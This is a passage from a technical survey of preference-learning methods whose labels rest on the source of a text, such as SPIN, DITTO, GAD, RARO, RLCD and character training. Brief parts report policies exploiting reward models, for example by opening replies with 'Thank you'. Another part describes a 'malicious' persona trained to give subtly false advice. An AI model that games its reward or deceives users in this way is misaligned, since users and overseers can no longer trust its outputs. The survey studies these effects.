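| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% | – |
| GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 without examples | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |

Source labels suit style imitation unusually well because the goal is to resemble the source. Mannerisms that would be shortcuts in other tasks are part of what the user wants. The test with GPT-4 measures this resemblance. The user study is more independent, because participants chose the email they preferred. But participants could write their examples by editing GPT-4 drafts, often changing nearly half of the text, so those examples were still partly written by a model.

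Shaikh and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured the win rate on CMCC. The full method scored 70.1%. It scored 68.1% without the pairs that rank later models above earlier ones, so the doubtful ordering contributed little. It scored 63.6% without the pairs that set the person's text against earlier models' texts, and 57.3% when all rejected texts were written at the start. The largest drop, to 45.8%, came from updating the reference model every round, as SPIN does. The researchers suspect that, with seven examples, these updates let the model overfit.

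Shaikh and colleagues also adapt the proof behind D-REX to argue that DITTO can outperform the person it imitates. But they assume that the person's writing has the highest possible average reward by that person's own standard. Under that assumption, the model could surpass only a handful of examples that happened to fall below this average, and the experiments didn't test whether it does.

### Reward models learned from demonstrations

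SPIN and DITTO use the language model as its own reward model. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, train a separate one. They look for a reward under which the best policy would be likely to write the dataset's answers, and show that this is equivalent to

$$\max_{r}\;\min_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)}{\beta}\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

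where $y$ is the dataset's answer and $\tilde y$ is the policy's. The reward model widens the gap between the two answers. The policy narrows it by writing answers with higher rewards, without moving too far from the reference model. A comparison between dataset and model thus follows from the aim of imitation, even though nobody supplied any rejected answers. In theory the two updates alternate many times. To save computation, Li and colleagues trained the reward model once over the whole dataset and then trained the policy on it.

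One experiment tested whether comparing demonstrations with a model's own output teaches the model anything about quality. It used Anthropic-HH, a dataset of paired responses in which people had marked the more helpful or harmless one. Training used only the preferred response from each pair as a demonstration. On new pairs, a model trained with SFT gave the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Models trained with the reward method, or with a version that needs no separate reward model, favored the preferred response, so the comparison had taught them a distinction that matched human judgment.

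The policy results are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues used the same existing reward model to select the 10,000 best responses for training and to score the trained policies. A policy that imitated those responses closely would score well whether or not people liked its responses.

SPIN is the special case of the version without a separate reward model where the model rewrites its answers only once per round. Li and colleagues tried five rewrites per round, again with Zephyr-7B and UltraChat200k. After two rounds the average score was 61.03, compared with 61.02 for SPIN and 59.48 at the start. Two rounds of SPIN raised the average score by about four points in Chen and colleagues' tests but by only 1.5 in Li and colleagues' tests.

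### Discriminators that keep training

A policy learns to exploit the mistakes of a frozen reward model, so two papers from November 2025 retrain the reward model alongside the policy, as adversarial imitation does for simulated robots.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* introduces generative adversarial distillation (GAD), in which the chosen answers come from a model, GPT-5-Chat. In the first stage, which makes one pass over 200,000 prompts, the student learns from GPT-5-Chat's answers by SFT while the discriminator learns to score those answers above the student's. In the second stage, which makes two more passes, the student writes several answers to each prompt, reinforcement learning favors those that the discriminator scores above the group's average, and the discriminator trains on the new answers. The developer can reuse GPT-5-Chat's stored answers throughout.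 *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* points out that methods in which the teacher scores each new student answer need constant and costly access to the teacher.

With GPT-4o as the judge, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after SFT alone and 52.1 after GAD, while the teacher scored 51.7. On three sets of prompts from other sources, SFT left the same student's scores unchanged or slightly lower, while GAD raised all three. The SFT student shared more short phrases with the teacher than the GAD student did but scored lower, so GAD's gains didn't come from copying wording. The GAD student's higher score than the teacher's is weak evidence that a student can surpass the model it imitates, because the margin is 0.4 points and the researchers picked the checkpoint with the best GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length. In nearly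 all comparisons, human annotators preferred GAD to the alternative more than half the time, but these comparisons didn't include the teacher.

The discriminator's first training stage also matters. Without it, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, compared with 49.2 for SFT alone and 50.8 for full GAD.

A discriminator that trains only on the student's latest answers can lose the ability to detect older faults. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student whose typical fault changes from invented facts to unhelpful refusals. The discriminator then trains on few invented facts, although the student could easily return to them. To prevent this, they fill half of each discriminator batch with stored pairs from recent versions of the student. The student still trains only on its new answers.

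The stored pairs also make the reward more stable. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The ideal discriminator scores A above B by $\log 16$, or 2.77 points. If earlier versions of the student chose A half the time and supply half of the rejected answers, the difference shrinks to 2.01 points. A still scores higher, but one unusual update to the student has less effect on the reward.

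With the same amount of discriminator training, the stored pairs improved results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over GAD's approach, across two students, three judges and four sets of prompts. They also made the discriminator more reliable. With new answers only, its accuracy fell below 50% six times, meaning it scored the student's answers above the teacher's more often than not, compared with once with stored pairs. The result agrees with Alami and colleagues' finding about SPIN and with the tests of DITTO, in which older rejected answers also helped.

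### A discriminator that can call a tie

The other method from November 2025, RARO, makes the discriminator reason in words before it decides. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces it for tasks that have expert answers but no program to check new ones. One language model acts as both the policy and the discriminator, which the paper calls the critic. The policy reasons about a question and gives an answer. The critic sees this answer and the expert's in the same prompt, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns one point for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy earns one point when the critic picks the policy's answer by mistake. Both earn partial credit for a tie.

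Allowing the critic to declare a tie addresses a weakness of source labels, which always mark one answer as better. When the policy is nearly as good as the expert, a critic that has to pick one answer can only guess, so the policy receives random rewards. In one of the best settings, the critic earned 0.55 points for a tie, so it scores higher on average by declaring one whenever its chance of identifying the expert's answer is below 55%.

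Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown puzzles (combining four numbers to make 24), math problems from the DeepMath dataset, and poetry writing. The poetry score is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

| Training method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poems, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
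| SFT on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Three rounds of DPO, expert always chosen | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

DPO used the same assumed ordering as RARO but did worse than SFT on all three tasks, so how a developer uses source labels can matter more than the labels themselves. RARO also benefits from the tasks it was tested on. Its critic compares final answers without the reasoning behind them, and the answer to a mathematics problem contains few stylistic clues, so the most reliable way to identify the expert's answer is to work out which one is correct.

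The critic learned more than how to recognize the expert. Cai and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and had the critic pick one through a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%, even though the same model wrote every answer.

Removing the tie lowered the same model's accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%, and showing the critic one answer at a time lowered it to 36.9%. Removing the store of past answers that the critic also trains on lowered it the most, to 35.4%, which is about the same as SFT alone (35.7%).

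For poems, the assumption that the expert's text is better than the model's became less reliable during training. GPT-5 preferred the model's poem in 1.2% of comparisons before training and in 25% by the end. By then, a rule that always prefers the expert's poem would have mislabelled a quarter of the pairs, by GPT-5's judgment.

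## Where human-written text no longer wins

A rule that always prefers the human's text is better suited to poetry than to some other kinds of writing, where it failed years ago. Its accuracy depends on the task, who judges, and who wrote the human text, which may be a summary scraped from a web forum, an answer from a paid contractor, or a passage by a trained novelist.

### Summaries and translations

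Reddit users often end a long post with a one- or two-sentence summary, and researchers have collected these as reference answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes models trained on human comparisons of summaries. Human judges preferred the models' summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). A developer who always marked the human summary as preferred would have mislabelled about three pairs in five. On news articles, which the models were not specifically trained to summarize, their summaries were nearly as good as the human references.

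Assuming that human text beats model text worked much better against weaker models. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), human evaluators preferred GPT-3's summaries to human-written ones in only 19% of comparisons. Against the same human summaries, InstructGPT won 35%, and a model fine-tuned on summaries revised to follow people's written comments won 51%, with a margin of error of five points. Always labeling the human summary as better would therefore have been right about 81% of the time against GPT-3, but only about 49% against the fine-tuned model.

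In machine translation, developers have long treated human reference translations as correct. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) gives an example from FLORES-200, a standard test set, in which the reference omits part of the original sentence, while GPT-4 and ALMA, a specialised translation model, produce better translations. The paper also scores references and machine translations with two automatic quality models of about 10 billion parameters each, and many references score lower than the machine translations. It uses these two quality models because their scores best matched human preferences, but no person compared the translations, so the result is weaker evidence than the Reddit one.

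*Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (2024) describes a preference dataset with translations by people, ChatGPT and the translation service DeepL. Most of the chosen translations came from ChatGPT, and many of the human ones were rejected. The preferences again came from an automatic measure of how well the words of the translation match those of the original. Such a measure can catch an omission but may miss clumsy style.

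### Fiction by trained writers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared AI with a higher standard of human writing than Reddit summaries. They paid 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages for each author. For 30 of the 50 authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on that author's complete works.

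The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and machine passages without knowing the source. The table shows how often they preferred the human passage. The shares for the prompted models are calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

| Model | Question | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Which is better written? | 73% | 43% |
| Prompted | Which is closer to the author's style? | 71% | 49% |
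| Fine-tuned | Which is better written? | 42% | 30% |
| Fine-tuned | Which is closer to the author's style? | 26% | 20% |

Each percentage is also the accuracy, as judged by those readers, of labels that always mark the human text as better than the model's. For writing quality with the prompted models, the same labels on the same pairs are 73% correct according to the MFA readers and 43% correct according to the general readers.

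The general readers also disagreed with each other. Their agreement on the quality of the prompted passages was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is full agreement, compared with 0.41 for the MFA readers. Their overall preference for the models is therefore a slight tendency across many different tastes, and it is weak evidence of which passage in a given pair is better. The MFA readers may be biased, because they were judging their fellow writers' work, though never their own passages.

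Both groups preferred the fine-tuned models' passages to the MFA writers', so a rule favoring the MFA writers would have been wrong more often than right. Human writing was still worth imitating, though, because the models had learned from the books of prize-winning authors. The quality test didn't compare the models' passages with those authors' own.

Two larger tests used ordinary readers. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Because there were only three stories on each side, the difference may reflect those particular stories. Chakrabarty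 and colleagues also cite a blind quiz by *The New York Times* in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the machine's text.

FlowingData (2026) points out that the quiz used short, isolated passages, which don't have to stay coherent for long, and expects longer pieces to favor human writers. The same reservation applies to the 450-word passages. None of these experiments compared novels written by models and humans.

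### Technical work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives models tasks that people have also completed and rates each task by how long the people took. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress by public models at work relevant to AI research. In METR's original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. The new results continue this exponential trend for some abilities, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. If a developer paired human programmers' solutions with a model's and always preferred the human's, labels that were mostly correct at the start of a year could be mostly wrong by the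 end.

Developers seldom need source labels for such tasks, though, because a program can test the solutions. Experts are more clearly ahead of models where success is hard to check. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For most pairs of evaluation designs, a label that prefers the expert's design to the model's would probably still be right.

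### Bias in the judges

Developers often use language models to compare texts, and these models may favor machine writing. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI–AI bias*, adapted a method from studies of hiring discrimination. They had language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, choose between two options, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models favored the machine-described product more than people did, and did the same with study abstracts and film summaries, as Search Engine Journal's *AI Systems Often Prefer AI-Written Content, Study Finds* reports.

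The comparison with people matters because machine text is sometimes better. If the machine's descriptions were simply clearer, people should have preferred them just as often. A narrower version of the problem is self-preference bias, a model's tendency to favor its own output. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studies this bias in résumé screening.

A judge biased toward machine text will overcount errors in labels that rank human text above model text, so GPT-5's estimate that a quarter of the poetry labels were wrong by the end of training may be too high. But GPT-5 rarely picked the untrained model's poems, so it can't have been choosing machine text regardless of quality.

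Disclosing the source shifts judgments toward human-written text. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants gave poems and stories lower ratings when they believed a machine had written them. In the Villanova study, ChatGPT's stories gained a further 3% when readers thought a person had written them. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which readers found the same metaphors more meaningful when told they came from a famous poet rather than a computer program. As its title indicates, language models share this preference for work presented as human. A model judge may therefore switch from favoring machine text to favoring human text when the source is shown.

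Experienced readers can sometimes recognize a hidden source. In the MFA experiment, the AI detector Pangram classified 97% of the prompted models' passages as machine-written, and the higher its confidence score, the less the MFA readers liked the passage. The density of clichés explained about 16% of this effect. The rest could come from other faults, or from a dislike of anything that sounds machine-written. After the models were fine-tuned, Pangram flagged only 3% of their passages, and the effect largely disappeared. The general readers hadn't penalized detectable passages even before fine-tuning. Ordinary readers may not notice the signs. In a second Villanova experiment, about 900 people identified the kind of author correctly in 39% of cases in one test and 52% in another.

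### Reward models for prose

No program can check whether a paragraph is well written, so developers who want better prose from a model need some other source of labels. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used experts' edits. They took their training data from LAMP, a collection of 1,282 paragraphs that language models wrote and professional writers then edited, and always marked the edited version as better.

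This assumption is safer than a general rule that human text beats machine text. The editor, like a robot operator who takes over from a policy, has seen what the model did and changed what seemed wrong. The two versions also share most of their content, so the label is less likely to depend on the subject or plot. Each version also had a quality score from 1 to 10. The best reward model, which Chakrabarty and colleagues built from the small language model ModernBERT-Large, learned from both the comparisons and the scores.

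They tested it on five sets of paired texts. The table shows how often it, Pangram, and GPT-4o as a judge each agreed with the recorded preference. Pangram has no training in judging quality.

| Test set | Texts compared | Reward model | Pangram | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and machine | 99.8% | 100.0% | 7.5% |
| Art or Artifice | Human and machine, or two machine texts | 80.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% |
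| LAMP, test pairs | Machine drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| Style Mimic | Two human texts | 67.3% | 47.3% | 47.7% |
| LM Arena | Two machine texts, judged by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.4% |
| Average | | 74.3% | 65.0% | 40.9% |

Pangram's perfect score on Synthetic Mirror shows that the human text is the preferred one in every pair. Recognizing machine text is therefore enough to score well, so the reward model's 99.8% there isn't evidence that it can judge quality. Without this test set, the reward model averages 67.9%, Pangram 56.2% and GPT-4o 49.3%. The reward model still beats Pangram, so it did learn something besides how to tell human text from machine text. On LM Arena, where the public chose the preferred text, it did no better than chance. Training on expert edits didn't enable it to predict public preferences, which fits the disagreement between MFA-trained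 and general readers.

GPT-4o chose the machine's text in more than nine out of ten Synthetic Mirror pairs. Adding five worked examples to its prompt raised its score on this set to only 39.5%. A difference in taste between experts and the public probably doesn't explain a preference this strong, since the general readers in the fiction experiment chose the prompted models' passages only 57% of the time.

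A test with nine professional writers gives better evidence about the reward model because it used only machine-written texts, so the model couldn't succeed just by detecting human writing. For each of 100 drafts by GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, a model produced 20 edited versions. The writers ranked the draft, a random edited version and the version the reward model scored highest. Their average ranks were 1.58 for the highest-scoring version, 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the draft, where 1 is best. A writer agreed with the reward model only 55% of the time when two scores differed by less than half a point, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

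For a later analysis, Chakrabarty and colleagues did assign scores by source. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, scored 10 each, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, scored 7.5 each, and retrained the reward model. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, while language models given brief instructions had medians between 4.8 and 6.6. When the instructions described the content in detail, the newest models scored about 7.0 and MFA students 8.6. Chakrabarty and colleagues concluded that language models remain far behind trained writers.

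This ranking partly repeats the assumption in the training data. Chakrabarty and colleagues take the reward model's high scores for authors who weren't in that data as evidence that it had generalized, but a detector of polished human prose would also have scored them highly. The MFA readers' blind verdicts on prompted models support the ranking, but both groups' verdicts on fine-tuned models contradict it. The scale also stops at 10, and every paragraph written by a prize-winning author was assigned that score, so a model that wrote better than these authors couldn't score higher.

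### When the policy is better than its human source

Once a model does something well more often than people do, always labeling the human text as better penalizes doing it well. Suppose human translations are complete 90% of the time and the model's 97%, and the two sources are otherwise identical. In 78% of the pairs where only one translation is complete, the complete one is the model's, so the label favors the incomplete one. The best-fitting reward gives a complete translation $\log(0.90/0.97) = -0.07$ points and an incomplete one $\log(0.10/0.03) = 1.20$, so the reward model would score an incomplete translation 1.28 points higher than a complete one.

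If DPO starts from this model and also uses it as the reference policy, the target policy with $\beta = 1$ produces complete translations 90% of the time, the same as the human source. With $\beta = 0.5$, the rate is only 71%, worse than either source. SFT on the human translations would also reduce quality, but its target would not fall below 90%.

The penalty grows as the model improves. If 99% of the model's translations were complete, a translation with an omission would score 2.40 points higher than a complete one. A good strategy that the human never uses, such as tunnelling in Breakout, is a more extreme case because the reward model's training data then contains no chosen example of it.

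Most models are better than people in some respects and worse in others. If the translation model also used more clichés than human translators, the same labels would teach it to avoid clichés and to leave things out. Reversing the rule, so that the model's translation always wins, would reward complete translations but also clichés.

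## Larger or better-prompted models over weaker ones

When models already write better than the people a developer could hire, the developer can use models to write both answers in a pair. The developer then assumes that the answer from the stronger model, or from the better of two prompts given to the same model, is the better answer. But a model that is stronger overall can still be worse at what the developer cares about.

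### Five LLaMA set-ups ranked in advance

In early 2023, most open chat models learned from either human demonstrations or the output of OpenAI's models. Kim and colleagues wanted to avoid both, so they used LLaMA, a family of Meta models trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Such a model behaves more like an assistant if its prompt begins with a few sample conversations. Earlier research had found that people tended to prefer larger models to smaller ones and longer prompts to shorter ones. Kim and colleagues turned this into three rules: a larger model beats a smaller one, more sample conversations beat fewer, and better conversations beat worse ones.

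Kim and colleagues wrote ten questions by hand, used the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA to expand these to about 10,000, and collected an answer to each question from five set-ups. Four set-ups used conversations that other researchers had written to show helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) behaviour. The top set-up used the Faithful prompt, three conversations that they had revised to be longer, more faithful to the question and better formatted.

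As a check on the ranking, GPT-4 compared each set-up's answers to 80 questions with those of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on InstructGPT's output. It judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped.

| Assumed rank | Parameters | Sample conversations | Wins over Alpaca | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 billion | 3, Faithful | 77 | 13 | 70 |
| 2 | 30 billion | 5, HHH | 39 | 21 | 100 |
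| 3 | 13 billion | 3, HHH | 17 | 17 | 126 |
| 4 | 7 billion | 3, HHH | 12 | 14 | 134 |
| 5 | 7 billion | 1, HHH | 12 | 15 | 133 |

The averages support the ranking except at the bottom, where two extra sample conversations made no difference. They don't support a ranking by size alone, because the 7-billion-parameter model with the Faithful prompt won 52 times, more than the 30-billion-parameter model with the HHH prompt. The better prompt improved results more than a fourfold increase in size did, according to a judge that may favor long answers.

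### Filtering out the worst labels

Individual answers often did not follow the assumed ranking, and the resulting wrong labels made the reward model's training unstable until it diverged. Kim and colleagues therefore filtered the pairs in two steps. Each question's five answers can form ten pairs, so 10,000 questions could have produced up to 100,000 pairs, but only 13,687 remained after filtering.

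The first step used simple rules to discard answers that contained or began with phrases such as "I don't know" or "well". It also discarded pairs in which the chosen answer was too short, since a very short answer from a raw model is often a failed generation. Keeping only pairs with a longer chosen answer would have taught the reward model to favor length, so a pair with a shorter chosen answer could also stay if that answer exceeded a threshold. Kim and colleagues set the threshold half a standard deviation below the average character count of the question's five answers. For example, if the mean is 400 and the standard deviation is 300, the threshold is 250. A chosen answer of 300 characters then passes even if the rejected answer has 600, but one of 200 passes only if the rejected answer is shorter.

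In one case, a user asked what the model could say about the moon. The 13-billion-parameter model replied, "What would you like to know?", while the smaller model gave several facts. The ranking favored the larger model's uninformative reply, but the length rule removed the pair.

The keyword and length rules can't detect false statements. The top-ranked set-up answered a question about languages in South America by adding 17.7 million Spanish speakers to 410 million and getting 537 million. An answer at the bottom of the ranking was just "Spanish." The rules would not remove a pair in which the answer with the wrong sum is labeled better.

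For the second step, Kim and colleagues trained another reward model on 20,000 pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. They kept a pair only if this model agreed with the label. The next table shows how often different reward models picked the answer that people preferred in the helpfulness part of the Anthropic-HH data.

| How the better answer was picked | Accuracy |
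|---|---|
| Always the longer answer | 59.4% |
| Reward model without the keyword and length rules | 55.5% |
| Reward model without the StackExchange check | 63.3% |
| Reward model with both filters | 65.2% |
| Reward model trained on StackExchange pairs | 63.7% |
| Reward model trained on 11,738 human comparisons | 65.2% |
| Reward model trained on 43,835 human comparisons | 71.8% |

Without the keyword and length rules, the assumed ordering produced a worse reward model than picking the longer answer. With both those rules and the StackExchange check, the reward model matched one trained on a similar number of human comparisons. But the filters depend on the answers themselves, so the surviving labels no longer reflect only the assumed ordering of sources, and the StackExchange check brings in human votes. A reward model trained on StackExchange pairs alone came within 1.5 points of the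 full method.

### What the filtered labels achieved

Kim and colleagues next used the reward model to select training text. The top-ranked set-up wrote four responses at each turn of a conversation, and the reward model picked one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 20,000 examples made this way, then trained it further by reinforcement learning with the same reward model, and called the result ALMoST.

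Selecting responses with the reward model raised the SFT model's win rate against Alpaca, as judged by GPT-4, from 40.0% to 54.3%. All four candidates came from the same set-up, so the reward model had learned more than how to tell the five set-ups apart. The choice of prompt had a larger effect, since the win rate was only 15.0% with the HHH prompt and no selection.

On a test of 221 questions, each with a better and a worse answer judged on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model picked the better answer 76.0% of the time. Vicuna, a LLaMA of the same size fine-tuned on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, scored 74.7%, and Alpaca scored 62.9%. The final ALMoST policy scored 68.8%, so training transferred only part of the reward model's ability to the policy. Reinforcement learning improved the policy's helpfulness and harmlessness scores but lowered its honesty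 score from 65.6% to 62.3%.

In blind comparisons on 80 questions, people preferred ALMoST to Alpaca 55.0% of the time. Against Vicuna, ALMoST won a quarter of the comparisons, tied a quarter and lost half. The training also weakened some general abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, accuracy fell from 31.3% for the original LLaMA to 28.9%.

Labels from the assumed ordering could replace the output of a 2022 OpenAI model as training data, but not the output of ChatGPT. Since 2025, methods based on model size have usually compared models from one family under the same prompt, which removes the effect of the sample conversations.

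### The same model under two prompts

A developer can also keep the model fixed and vary only the prompt. In *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had LLaMA write two replies to each conversation, one immediately after a hint such as "(harmless response)" and the other immediately after a hint such as "(harmful response)". They always marked the reply with the positive hint as chosen.

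Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the hints. The positive hint should make the desired trait more likely than the negative hint does, and the two should otherwise look as similar as possible. The second rule matters because the density ratio between the two kinds of reply reflects everything the model associates with the word "harmless". They advise developers to put more effort into matching the hints than into strengthening the contrast, because training amplifies even small differences.

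When the hints mentioned politeness, the trained model quickly learned to raise its reward by starting most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so many of these mentions were removed. In another experiment, the hints asked for harmlessness but not helpfulness. GPT-4 judged the resulting model less harmful than the original in 80.8% of comparisons, but the model often avoided harm by writing something irrelevant.

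The main experiments covered harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines, with about 40,000 prompts each. LLaMA wrote the pairs at either 7 or 30 billion parameters, and the model in training always had 7 billion. Yang and colleagues compared RLCD with three alternatives:

- **Judged pairs.** LLaMA writes two replies under the same prompt and then judges which is better.
- **Imitation.** The model learns by SFT from the replies with the positive hint and never sees the others.
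- **Relabelled pairs.** LLaMA writes RLCD's pairs, but its own judgment replaces the source label.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the RLCD model's output to the alternative's.

| Alternative | Size of the model writing the pairs | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged pairs | 7 billion | 84.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| Judged pairs | 30 billion | 60.3% | 47.8% | 35.9% |
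| Imitation | 7 billion | 69.7% | 89.5% | 71.8% |
| Imitation | 30 billion | 64.5% | 74.9% | 62.2% |
| Relabelled pairs | 7 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| Relabelled pairs | 30 billion | 54.6% | 47.3% | 36.4% |

Training on the pairs beat imitation, which shows that the rejected replies were useful. The comparison with relabelled pairs is the cleanest test of source labels, because only the labels differ. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA was much better at writing a harmful or harmless reply on request than at recognizing one. The 30-billion-parameter model judged replies well enough that its labels matched the source labels on two tasks and beat them on the third.

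At the larger size, human annotators rated RLCD more favorably than GPT-4 did. They preferred its outlines to those from judged pairs, 4.76 to 4.24 on a scale where the two scores add up to nine, while GPT-4 preferred the outlines from judged pairs. The annotators found no real difference in helpfulness. Current models are far more capable than a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA from 2023, so a developer today has less reason to expect labels based on prompts to be more accurate than a judge's.

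RLCD's reward models were also less accurate than you would expect from its policies' win rates. On pairs labelled by people, the one trained on the smaller model's text picked the more harmless reply only 52.4% of the time, compared with 55.9% for the one trained on the larger model's text. The reward models trained on judged pairs did worse than chance, at 35.6% and 45.7% respectively. Yang and colleagues suspect that a small model asked which reply is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and pick the worse one. RLCD avoids this problem because it never asks the model to compare two replies. The gap between the methods was small on helpfulness, where the accuracies with the larger model's text were 66.7% for RLCD and 66.2% for judged pairs.

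### Preferring a written character

The trait in the prompt can also be a whole personality. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a humorous one, a loving one and a malicious one. They gave these statements to a large model, GLM 4.5 Air, told it to stay in character, and used its answers as the chosen responses. For the rejected responses, they used a smaller model's answers to the same questions without the statements. They then trained the smaller model on these pairs with DPO. They did this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B as the smaller model.

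Here, a higher-ranked answer is more in character but not necessarily better. For the malicious character, the statements call for advice that looks helpful but misleads the user, so many chosen answers are deliberately and subtly false. Llama's MMLU accuracy fell from 67.4% to 53.9% after training on them.

This method breaks RLCD's rule of keeping everything else equal, because the two answers come from different models as well as different prompts. The label therefore also favors GLM 4.5 Air's general style and knowledge. Maiya and colleagues found that the small models' personalities became more alike after training on the loving character. They ranked about 150 traits by how much each model preferred to express them, and the average correlation between models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87. The shared character is probably the main cause, but the shared teacher may have contributed,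 and GLM 4.5 Air also judged which trait each answer expressed. To separate these effects, a researcher could train the small models on GLM's answers without any character.

After DPO, each small model wrote 12,000 texts in character, both reflections on itself and conversations with a copy of itself, and then trained on them with SFT. This second stage made the character more durable. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual manner and the trained model wrote the continuation. A classifier then predicted the character from the continuation. For Llama, the classifier's score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.79 after DPO alone and 0.95 after both stages.

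Maiya and colleagues conclude that the method has little effect on general ability unless the character calls for a change. Most of their results support this, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a character devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4% with the loving character. The developers probably didn't want this drop, since the flourishing character is supposed to tell hard truths.

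### Re-judging GPT-4's wins over a smaller model

Intel's dataset orca_dpo_pairs, which many open-source developers have used for DPO, contains 12,859 pairs. The chosen answers come from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, and the rejected ones from a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters. The labels are based on the assumption that OpenAI's models always give the better answer, which might seem safe because the gap in strength is large.

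Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, tested that assumption in *Clean a Preference Dataset with JudgeLMTask and GPT4-turbo*. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo read both answers in random order and scored each one. Argilla swapped the labels if the rejected answer scored higher and recorded a tie if the scores were equal.

| GPT-4 Turbo's verdict | Pairs | Share of the dataset |
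|---|---|---|
| Original label correct | about 6,900 | 53% |
| Tie | about 4,000 | 31% |
| Original label reversed | about 2,000 | 16% |

Excluding ties, the label was wrong in roughly 23% of the pairs. Some ties may come from the scoring, since two answers of slightly different quality can receive the same score.

Argilla then removed tied pairs, pairs whose better answer scored below 8, and pairs whose questions closely matched a set of school mathematics problems used to test models. This left 5,922 pairs, with the swapped ones in their new order. Argilla reports that a model trained on these did better than the same model trained on the full original dataset. In the Hugging Face announcement, dvilasuero (2024) also reported that the new model beat its baselines with 54% fewer pairs, but gave no scores.

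The filtering corrected labels, dropped ties and raised the quality of the chosen answers all at once. Any of these changes could have produced the gain, so this result doesn't show how much harm the wrong labels had done.

GPT-4 Turbo's judgments are also uncertain, because it is a model from the same company as the models that wrote the chosen answers. If it favors text like its own, the true number of reversed labels is higher than 2,000. Even an unbiased judgment depends on which quality matters most. A reader of the announcement pointed to a pair of summaries in which the chosen one followed an instruction to write a single sentence, while the rejected one contained more of the important information. The reader would have kept the label, but a developer training a model to write dense summaries might not.

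### Truthfulness and flattery in larger models

The errors in Intel's dataset could be mostly random, with a strong model occasionally giving a poor answer. Always preferring the stronger model's answers does more harm when that model is consistently worse on some trait.

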